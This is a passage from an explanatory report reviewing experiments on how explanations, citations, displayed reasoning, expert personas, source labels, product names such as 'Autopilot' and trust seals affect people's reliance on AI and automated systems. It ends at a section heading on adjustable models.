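Two tests help to show whether an explanation or source link works as evidence or raises trust just by being there. One is to replace its content with something irrelevant, such as a link to an unrelated page. If people still rely on the answer more than they would without the cue, its presence was enough. The other is to check how reading the content changes reliance. If the content works as evidence, people who read it should rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones.

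An explanation here means a set of reasons for an answer, which may not describe how the model reached it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a convincing explanation can leave out what influenced the model.

### Why people skip the check

An explanation that nobody checks can still persuade, because readers take fluent detail as a sign of competence. This is often reasonable with people, since it is hard to talk in detail about a subject one knows nothing about. But language models write fluently whether they are right or wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that users without the time or knowledge to judge an explanation fall back on superficial features such as fluency.

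Checking an AI system's answers takes effort. In one experiment, participants spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source link and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. Reading a model's reasoning can also be difficult. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that people understood summaries and after-the-fact explanations better than the raw reasoning of DeepSeek R1. If a system is right 95% of the time, a user has to check 20 answers on average to catch one error, so skipping the check may be sensible when little is at stake.

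Third, people accept a plausible reason in place of a verified one. When participants saw a right answer with no explanation or links, they wanted to ask a follow-up question 71.4% of the time. Adding an explanation cut this to 28.2%. For wrong answers, it cut the figure from 65.3% to 27.6%, so explanations satisfied people's curiosity about equally well whether the answer was right or wrong.

### Explanations and links on right and wrong answers

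In the experiment, 308 American participants each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with clickable links. Each participant saw all eight combinations once. They could open the links but were asked not to search elsewhere, and they received no feedback.

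The replies came from ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity in the summer of 2024. Theta was right half the time by design, so its accuracy doesn't reflect how accurate either product was. The last two columns of the table show the share of questions participants would answer correctly with a system that was right 50% or 90% of the time. The 90% column is a projection that assumes people would react to a more accurate system in the same way.

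| Theta's reply | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct decisions, AI right 50% | Correct decisions, AI right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

When shown only Theta's answer, participants agreed with it more often if it was wrong. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible. Participants also didn't give their own answer before seeing Theta's, so some of the agreement is coincidence. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

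Explanations raised agreement with Theta by 11.0 percentage points when it was right and 4.6 when it was wrong, and the two increases did not differ significantly. Links raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.0. These two changes differed significantly (p = 0.002), but the increase for right answers was not significant on its own. The evidence is therefore stronger that links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones than that links made people rely more on right ones.

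The best format depends on how accurate the system is. Links alone led to the most correct decisions in the experiment, but explanations alone are projected to do better once the AI is right more than about 75% of the time, because there are then fewer wrong answers for the links to expose.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, including the one about Brazil, while none of the explanations for right answers did. A contradiction was therefore useful evidence that an answer was wrong, but participants still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained one, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. The comparison rests on only three questions, and the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so the questions themselves may account for some of the difference.

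### What happened when people opened the links

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one every time they could. The table compares how often people answered correctly.

| | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No links in the reply | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Links, none opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| Links, at least one opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

Participants who opened a link agreed more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones, as one would expect if the pages worked as evidence. But participants chose whether to open the links, and those who did may have been more careful anyway. Even after opening a link, participants agreed with 63% of the wrong answers, although the links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages.

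Unopened links also improved people's opinion of the answer. Adding links to a right answer without an explanation raised ratings of how well Theta had justified it from 2.58 to 4.45 on a seven-point scale. Participants opened a link on only 28.2% of these replies. Even if all of those ratings had jumped from 1 to 7, the average would have risen by only 1.7 points, less than the observed increase of 1.87, so some of the increase must have come from replies whose links went unopened.

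People check sources more when someone is watching. In a preliminary study by the same researchers, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud on a video call, and they opened sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the experiment.

### Explanations with nothing in them

Other researchers have tested irrelevant explanations, which Kim and colleagues did not. They used "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but no informative content. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to jump the queue for a library photocopier. For a small request, 60% of people agreed when the researcher gave no reason, 94% when she claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the reason was "because I have to make copies".

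Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, used a mock-up of a diet app to test whether explanations raise trust even when they contain no useful information. Thirty people with a background in IT chose meals for a fictional mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw placebos such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". Median ratings on most of the trust questions were higher with either kind of explanation than with none, and ratings with placebos were about as high as with real explanations.

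For lunch, the app recommended a salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, compared with four of the ten people in each of the other groups. With so few people, this difference could be chance (p is about 0.09 by an exact test). The placebo explanation also had some content, because it told participants that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation". All four people who chose the salad in the placebo group said that they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to this promise rather than to the form of an explanation.

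A larger experiment, *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), tested whether people learn from placebo explanations. Its 189 participants practised choosing the best age to claim an American state pension. After each practice problem they saw the right answer with an informative explanation, a placebo or no explanation, and they later took a test without help. People who had seen informative explanations made smaller errors than those who had seen placebos (p = 0.0025), while placebos were no better than no explanation. Yet participants found the two kinds of explanation equally satisfying. The experiment measured learning, not reliance, but it shows that a satisfaction survey can fail to distinguish explanations that teach something from those that don't.

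Placebo explanations don't always persuade people. Shymanski and colleagues cite one study in which they strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier, and another in which they raised trust only when they seemed to come from a person. *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, reports that people judging whether Eurovision songs had won or lost were less likely to follow the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, an image-recognition experiment by Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), people underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. People can judge songs and pictures for themselves, which probably makes silly reasons easier to spot, so an empty explanation may need to be at least plausible to work.

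Having another AI model do the checking may not solve the problem. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 written explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use. The explanations did not make the models more accurate on any of five tasks, but the models reported higher confidence. A placebo control indicated that the presence of text raised their confidence, whatever the text contained. The explanations also seemed to make the models worse at flagging unreliable forecasts.

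### Citations to unrelated pages

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether citations raise trust even when they are irrelevant. They invited 303 people to ask GPT-4 ten questions each and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers had zero, one or five citations. The citations were either pages that a search engine had found for that answer or pages taken at random from other participants' questions.

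Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. After adjustment for demographics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with none. Trust with random citations was 0.27 points lower than with relevant ones, and only 0.13 higher than with none. According to the paper's abstract, citations increased trust even when they were random, but the spread of the ratings implies a standard error of about 0.1, so the 0.13-point difference could easily be due to chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each person gave ten ratings. Most of the effect therefore seems to have depended on the citations' relevance.

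Ding and colleagues counted a citation as checked if the participant moved the mouse over its number, which displayed the web address, so the experiment does not show what happens when people open an irrelevant citation. Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them. Answers whose random citations were checked averaged 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Seeing an irrelevant address may have removed any benefit from the citation, but people who already doubted an answer may also have been more likely to check. Checking a random citation did not make participants trust the chatbot's later answers less.

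*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) appears to contradict the finding that relevance matters. Li and Aral showed replies to nine search questions, on subjects such as vaccines and inflation, to 4,927 American adults. Links made people trust Google's AI-written replies more and made them more willing to share the replies, and it made no difference whether the links were valid.

However, to make the invalid version, the researchers replaced only one link in each of seven of the nine replies with a broken, invalid or invented one. They left the other two replies unchanged because those already contained invented links. The result is good evidence that people overlook a bad link among good ones, but it doesn't show that a reply with only bad links would be equally persuasive. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, all the citations on an answer were random, which may be why people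 rated them lower. Both experiments measured attitudes, so neither shows whether people would act on a badly sourced answer.

Placing the evidence next to each claim makes the claim easier to check. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that does this for questions about research papers. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one (d = 0.44), but their reliance on it did not change significantly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made more use of the underlying evidence reported less trust in the AI, while those who made more use of its explanations reported more. This is a correlation, so using the evidence may have lowered people's trust, or people who were already sceptical may have been more likely to look at it.

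### Reasoning on display

Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and chatbots often show users this text or a summary of it. It looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but it may not be accurate. Its style alone can affect how people judge the chatbot. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), participants found a chatbot trustworthy and competent when its visible "thinking" emphasised expertise, and warm and caring when it emphasised emotional support.

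Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether showing people an AI's reasoning makes them neglect what they know and the AI does not. Their 752 participants acted as hiring managers. For each candidate, they made a decision, saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and decided again. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both knew the candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating of personality fit, which mattered most to the correct decision, and they knew the AI lacked it. The researchers designed the task so that the AI was more accurate than people in the first 20 rounds and less accurate in the next 20.

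| | No reasoning shown | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, first phase | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, second phase | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from first to second phase | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Showing the AI's reasoning raised agreement with it in both phases, by about 4 points in the second. Extensive reasoning was no more persuasive than brief reasoning, whereas longer explanations raised users' confidence in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. People who saw no reasoning gained the most from the extra information, partly because they started from a lower level of accuracy, as displayed reasoning had modestly improved accuracy in the first phase. Displayed reasoning helped people while the AI's judgment was better than theirs, but hurt them when it was not.

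Reasoning can also help people judge individual answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, 2026) asked high-school graduates whether an AI's answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam were right. Half of the answers were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 people saw something different alongside the answers.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
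|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Showing full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so it helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as much as arguments for and against did. These figures don't support the abstract, which describes reasoning traces as "persuasive but not informative" and reports that they increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right. However, each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so differences of less than about 13 points could be chance.

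A reader's impression of the reasoning was still a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly.

People are more likely to notice some kinds of flaw than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in some of an AI's chains of reasoning about moral situations, then showed 800 people one chain each and asked whether it contained a mistake. People reported an error in 69.0% of the chains with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail, and only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound chains. Confident wording made people less likely to report an error but didn't change how much they agreed with the verdict or trusted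 the system.

These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, where nobody asks the reader to look for mistakes. A reader can spot a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by looking at the picture, but they can notice a missing step only if they know what should have been there.

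## Expert titles, company names and seals of approval

Readers who can't check an answer's reasoning can still consider its source. People often do this with one another, usually with good reason, since a pharmacist knows more about drug interactions than most people do. AI systems can carry similar marks of authority, such as a doctor's title, a famous company's name or a certifier's badge. Like the logo in the earlier example, these marks normally stay the same from one answer to the next, so at best they are evidence of the system's average accuracy, and some are not evidence of accuracy at all.

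### The same article from two sources

Psychologists use the term source credibility for how expert and honest an audience thinks a source is. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested its effect by giving Yale students articles on four current controversies and naming different sources for identical texts. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine named as its source either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 93.7% of students considered trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1.3% considered trustworthy.

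Articles from trusted sources changed opinions more. The share of readers who moved toward an article's position, minus the share who moved away, was 23.0% with a trusted source and 6.6% with a distrusted one. The gap was widest for the submarine article, at 36% compared with zero. An article on the future of cinemas changed opinions slightly more when it was attributed to a gossip columnist than to *Fortune* magazine (16.7% compared with 12.9%), but only about 30 students read each version.

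Students learned about as much from trusted sources as from distrusted ones, averaging 3.36 and 3.26 right answers on a four-question quiz, but they differed in whether they accepted the conclusion. Four weeks later the difference in opinion had almost gone, because agreement with the trusted sources had faded and agreement with the distrusted ones had grown. Hovland and Weiss suggest this happened because readers no longer connected the argument with its source. People who act on AI advice immediately do so when its source has the most influence on them.

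The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of expertise. Oppenheimer probably knew more about atomic power than *Pravda*'s writers did, but American students in 1951 also had reason to doubt *Pravda*'s motives. Every student saw a source named with each article, so the results can't separate the benefit of a trusted source from the damage done by a distrusted one. Hovland and Weiss think the damage explains most of the gap. If so, an expert title may raise trust in an AI system less than these figures suggest, because the usual alternative is a system with no title, not one that people distrust.

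The students had good reason to consider the source. Medical journals reject weak papers and medical boards fail weak candidates, so a journal's name or a doctor's licence is evidence of accuracy. But a developer can give a chatbot the title "Dr" without it passing any such check, so the title is evidence only if systems that have it tend to be more accurate.

### Telling a model to be an expert

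A title could make a system more accurate when it is part of the prompt. Users and developers often begin a prompt with an instruction such as "You are an expert in cardiology", known as an expert persona. They hope that imitating an expert will make the model's answers more accurate.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested the effect of telling six language models to act as experts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a small model correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when told to be a mathematics expert. Hu and colleagues suggest that the persona shifts the model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts, though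 they did not test this directly.

The same personas improved scores for writing, extracting information and some other open-ended tasks. An AI judge gave those scores, and Hu and colleagues note that the science persona added no knowledge but made the answers more structured, closer to the format expected in the scoring. An expert persona can therefore make a model's answers look better on some tasks while making it less accurate on others.

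*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 sets of questions with known answers and reached a more favourable conclusion. Depending on the model and the kind of persona, expert personas improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the sets. The large model Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of the sets when the persona was moderately specialised, such as an expert in ancient history. But with very narrow experts, such as one in Minoan civilisation, Gemma-2-27B did significantly worse on 22% of the sets and better on only 11%.

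These results may conflict less than they seem to. A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't rule out a small loss. On the smallest set, which had 200 questions, a loss of three or four percentage points would usually not be statistically significant. The two teams also used different models and questions.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that irrelevant details could affect a model's accuracy more than expertise. Telling a model its name or favourite colour reduced accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. This figure is the worst result from a group of names or colours, so chance exaggerates it a little, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a drop that large. A first name did not raise users' trust in the financial-adviser experiment described earlier, but putting one in the prompt can affect accuracy.

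Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, tested newer models on longer tasks. They took requests from real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role, and compared replies with and without that role. An AI judge scored the content against checklists, and a program checked whether the replies obeyed explicit instructions, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. The table shows how adding the role changed scores for five of the eight models, in percentage points of each scale.

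| Model | Expert depth | Correctness of specialist claims | Obeying explicit instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +4.5 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.6 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +1.6 | −29.3 |
| Qwen3.5 (largest version) | +19.3 | +9.1 | −28.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +0.5 | −30.1 |

In all eight models, the role improved the depth of the answers more than their correctness. Readers who take specialist detail as a sign of accuracy would therefore tend to overestimate the improvement in correctness. An AI judge scored correctness higher with the role in seven of the eight models, but the detail may have inflated those scores too.

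According to the paper's abstract, personas also increase unsupported details, including citations. The figures support this only weakly. Scores for avoiding such details fell for six models and rose for two, and none changed by more than 2.5 points.

Expert personas help some models on some tasks and harm others. A user who sees only the title "AI cardiologist" doesn't know whether the persona helps or harms, or whether the developer changed anything except the title. The title is therefore poor evidence for that user, even of the system's average accuracy.

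### Medical advice labelled as human or AI

Researchers measure the effect of a title by keeping the advice the same and changing who seems to have given it. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,280 participants, who saw four exchanges from a fictional health platform on subjects such as colonoscopy and quitting smoking. The researchers attributed the replies to a human doctor, an AI chatbot, or the two working together. ChatGPT had drafted all the replies and a physician had checked them, so only the third label was accurate.

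Participants rated the advice as more reliable and more empathetic when they thought a doctor alone had written it. In the first experiment, reliability ratings were 0.28 standard deviations higher with the doctor label than with the AI label. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the doctor label would give a higher rating than a random person who saw the AI label about 58% of the time. The labels did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand, so the AI label didn't lower every rating.

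Advice from a doctor and an AI together scored no better than advice from an AI alone. This is surprising if participants were judging accuracy, because a doctor's review should catch some of a chatbot's mistakes. Participants may have been reacting to the mention of AI, or assuming the doctor would not check carefully.

In the second experiment, participants were also less willing to follow advice that involved AI (a difference of at least 0.31 standard deviations). The labels made no detectable difference to whether participants then saved a link to the platform. Of those who had seen the doctor label, 19.3% saved it, compared with 18.5% of those who had seen the AI label. With 410 people in each group, the AI label is unlikely to have reduced the share by more than about 6 percentage points. However, saving a link measures interest in a service, not reliance on its advice. The researchers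 excluded the 9.4% of participants who couldn't say at the end who had supposedly written the replies, so the effect on ratings may be smaller among ordinary readers, who can overlook a label.

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* reports that people found advice more credible when it seemed to come from a licensed nurse than from an AI. The source mattered less than whether the advice was intuitive, especially when the risk was high. Relying on intuition helps people reject bad advice when their expectations are sound, but it also leads them to reject correct advice that surprises them.

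In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician's competence at 3.85 when the description didn't mention AI and at 3.58 when it said the physician used AI in treatment. Using AI for administration lowered the rating to 3.71, although doing paperwork with AI seems to reveal little about medical skill. People were also less willing to make an appointment whenever the description mentioned AI.

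If people trust advice more when it comes from a doctor, a chatbot can gain trust by posing as one. California's Assembly Bill 489, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers and operators of AI systems from using terms, letters or phrases that imply a licensed person is giving health advice when none is. The ban covers both what the system writes and how it is advertised, and the state's professional licensing boards can enforce it. The law removes a title that would lead patients to assume training and supervision that don't exist, but it doesn't require the advice to be accurate.

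### Physicians who mistrust the label but follow the advice

Patients have little besides the source by which to judge medical advice, whereas physicians can examine the case themselves. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues asked 265 physicians to diagnose eight patients from chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with advice, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had written all the advice, but some physicians read that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

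The 138 radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it was labeled as coming from AI. The ratings from the other 127 physicians, who worked in emergency or internal medicine, didn't differ significantly. The label didn't detectably change how many diagnoses either group got right, so the radiologists' lower opinion of AI advice didn't visibly help them reject it when it was wrong or lead them to reject it when it was correct.

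This null result is not very precise. For radiologists, the published coefficient and its standard error are consistent with odds of a correct diagnosis up to 2.2 times as high under one label as under the other. The accuracy of the advice had a much clearer effect. Radiologists did about 40% better with right advice than with wrong, and the other physicians about 38% better. When the advice was wrong, 28% of radiologists and 42% of the others misdiagnosed both cases. Some would have missed these diagnoses without any advice, but the experiment had no unaided group from which to estimate how many.

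Physicians don't always rate advice lower when it is labeled as coming from an AI. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, they rated it higher. Their diagnoses were most accurate when the advice had both the AI label and markings on the X-ray. All the advice was correct, so the experiment could not show whether the label would also have made physicians accept errors. Whether the label raises or lowers ratings evidently depends on the people, the task and perhaps the year.

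In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, mental health clinicians guessed whether an AI or a human expert had written psychological advice. They did no better than chance, but they gave higher ratings to advice they thought a human had written. Believing the author was human may have raised their ratings, or they may have assumed that advice they liked came from a human. Experiments that assign author labels at random avoid this ambiguity.

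The label "AI" is applied to both excellent and useless systems, so on its own it is weak evidence of a particular system's accuracy. If the label discourages people from using a system that is more accurate than they are, it causes underreliance, and removing it would improve their decisions. But removing it would also prevent users from applying what they know about AI, such as its tendency to write fluently even when it is wrong.

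### AI support that doesn't exist

An AI label can also raise expectations when there is no AI. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) asked people to solve word puzzles, sometimes with what they believed was an AI that adapted the task to them. The puzzles were equally difficult throughout, and no AI gave any support. In two experiments, with 369 and 100 participants, people expected to do better with the supposed AI and still believed it had helped after they finished the puzzles.

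These participants were judging their own performance with a tool and had no advice to accept or reject. This may partly explain why the label helped here but hurt in the medical experiments. People can welcome AI as an assistant and still prefer a doctor's opinion to a chatbot's.

Participants with higher expectations also tended to solve more puzzles. This correlation doesn't establish that believing in the AI improved anyone's performance, because people who are good at word puzzles have reason to expect to do well. The experiments do show that user satisfaction is poor evidence that an AI feature works. A company that compares users of a new "AI-powered" tool with users of an unlabelled one may be measuring the effect of the description. To separate that effect from the effect of the AI, it would need a third group given the same description but no working AI.

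### What drivers infer from "Autopilot"

Some product names imply what a system can do. "Autopilot", for example, suggests that a car can drive itself. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, tested five such names in a survey of more than 2,000 drivers. All five belonged to systems that could steer and control speed but needed the driver's constant attention. The survey gave drivers only the names, without the carmakers or any description, and asked each driver about two of them.

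*New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (IIHS, 2019) reports that 48% of people asked about a driving system named "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. For each of the other names (Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist), at most 33% thought so. With about 800 responses for each name, chance can't explain a gap of 15 points. More people also thought it would be safe to text or read a book with Autopilot, and 6% thought they could take a nap, compared with 3% for the other systems.

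The drivers' answers did not match the real differences between the systems. Super Cruise was the only one of the five that did not warn drivers who took their hands off the wheel, because it used a camera to check that they were watching the road. Yet more people thought hands-off driving was safe with Autopilot than with Super Cruise. A person who judged the systems by name would therefore have been most relaxed about letting go of the wheel in a car that warned against it.

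Many drivers had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot in the news, so the survey can't completely separate the effect of the word from that of its reputation. It also measured drivers' beliefs about safety rather than how they drove. Owners see manuals and warnings that the respondents did not, which could correct a false impression.

*Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, from IIHS, reports a later survey of people who used such systems. Users of Autopilot and Super Cruise were more likely than users of ProPILOT Assist to do things that took their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. This behavior is closer to reliance, but the survey doesn't isolate the effect of the name. General Motors designed Super Cruise for hands-free driving and advertised it with drivers clapping along to a song. People who want to do other things while driving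 may also choose different cars. IIHS attributes the differences to both design and marketing.

### California's case against Tesla

Regulators can act against a product name without measuring how much it changes how people drive. In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading advertising. The complaint cited the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and a statement on Tesla's website that the system was designed for trips with no action by the person in the driver's seat. Tesla's cars could not drive themselves when it published that statement.

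An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and found against Tesla. In December, the California DMV announced that it had accepted the judge's findings but reduced the proposed penalty, a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The department put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and said it would suspend the dealer licence if Tesla did not deal with the name "Autopilot" within 60 days.

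The California DMV reported in February that Tesla had complied by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing and would keep its licences (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

Tesla also went to court to overturn the finding. According to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, Tesla argues that the department produced no evidence that any Californian consumer was confused, and that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing repeated warnings. The 2019 survey found that the name alone gives many people a false idea of what is safe, but it did not test whether they still have that idea after seeing the warnings. Tesla could also point out that airline pilots supervise their autopilots, so the literal meaning of "autopilot" is close to the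 truth, but the survey suggests that many drivers don't understand the word that way.

In a separate lawsuit, Tesla customers in California accused the company of overstating its cars' capacity for full self-driving. A judge allowed thousands of them to sue together, but an appeals court reversed that decision in October 2026. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the customers could not show that everyone in the group had seen Tesla's statement. The court did not decide whether the statement was false.

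In the same month, Tesla began calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites while it sought approval there, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Its American site kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Researchers could use the two names to study how wording affects real drivers, but a simple comparison would be unreliable because the rules, roads and software versions also differ.

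### Company names

A company's name can be good evidence of average accuracy, as the logo was in that example. Customers who have seen a company's products work well have some reason to expect the next one to work too.

A company's name is weaker evidence of accuracy when it covers several systems. Both Llama models in the five-language experiment came from Meta, for example, but the smaller one's strongly worded answers were wrong more often, and users could not tell from the company's name which model they were getting. A company can also replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the logo.

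There is little direct evidence of how much company names affect reliance on AI. The driver survey omitted them by design, and the medical experiments compared humans with AI rather than AI from different companies. Hovland and Weiss compared famous publications, but they studied changes in students' opinions on public controversies rather than whether students accepted a factual answer. It would therefore be a mistake to apply their 16-point gap to chatbots.

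A useful experiment would show people the same answers, some right and some wrong, under several company names, and count how often they changed their own answers to match. Some participants might follow a well-known company's system because its products have performed well. They would be using evidence, even though the name is uninformative within the experiment. Telling some participants how accurate the system is on the task would help separate the effect of this knowledge from the effect of the name itself. If a famous name still raised reliance among those participants, their knowledge of the company's record would be unlikely to explain it.

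### Seals that attract the wrong applicants

A seal of approval is meant to show that an outsider has checked the product. Its value as evidence depends on which applicants the certifier rejects. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman checked websites that displayed such seals against data on website safety. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier of privacy practices, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one.

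The explanation is adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the people its maker least wants to accept it. A respected shop gains little from a seal because its customers already trust it. A dubious site has more to gain, so it is more likely to apply, and a lax certifier approves it.

Suppose that out of 10,000 sites, 9,700 are honest and 300 are dubious, and that 3% of the honest sites and 7% of the dubious ones apply for a seal. That makes 291 honest applicants and 21 dubious ones. If the certifier accepts them all, 6.7% of the sites with a seal are dubious, compared with 2.9% of those without one. A visitor who sees the seal should therefore lower their odds that the site is honest from about 32 to 1 to about 14 to 1. Most sites with the seal are still honest, so visitors may never notice that the seal is a bad sign.

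If the certifier instead rejects nine out of ten dubious applicants and no honest ones, about two dubious sites remain among the 291 honest ones, and the seal raises the odds that a site is honest to roughly 140 to 1. The badge looks the same in both cases, so a visitor who doesn't know how the certifier works can't tell them apart. Edelman found some support for this difference in practice. BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, seemed to be a mildly good sign.

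These results come from websites in the 2000s, but adverse selection could affect seals for AI systems in the same way. An unknown developer has more to gain from a seal than a famous developer does, and a certifier paid by applicants has a reason not to reject many of them.

Even a strict certifier may have tested something other than what the user cares about. A privacy seal on a medical chatbot covers how the company handles patients' data, so a chatbot with the seal could still give the wrong dose. Official approval can be just as narrow. Claims Journal reports that when Dutch regulators approved Tesla's system in April 2026, they stressed that the European version was more restricted than the American one and that a car equipped with it "is not self-driving".

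## Letting users make small changes to the output

Some systems let people change the result before they use it. A navigation app may let a driver drag the route, and a sales forecasting tool may let a manager enter a different figure. Designers can add such a control to any model, accurate or not, so its presence is no evidence of accuracy. Yet in several forecasting experiments, it raised the share of people who chose to use a model by more than 20 percentage points. That is a larger change in behaviour than giving a system a voice, name or title has produced in most cases.

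### Why people reject models that outperform them

Researchers began testing these controls as a remedy for algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) uses "algorithm" to mean any formula that makes forecasts from evidence. Decades of research have found that such formulas usually predict job performance, reoffending and illness better than people do, but many professionals ignore them. In one survey the paper cites, only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms for clinical predictions.

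In earlier experiments by the same three researchers, most people chose an algorithm's forecasts over their own when they knew nothing about its performance. Once they had seen it make mistakes, they were much more likely to choose a human's forecasts, even if they had also seen the algorithm beat the human. Even the best forecasts of most real events are sometimes wrong, so people who react this way will end up rejecting almost every algorithm whose results they see.

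It is now less clear how common this reaction is. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) again found, in research with 1,199 participants, that people tend to judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than identical human ones. But *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) notes that other researchers now dispute whether people hesitate to use algorithms by default.

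### A model that people can adjust

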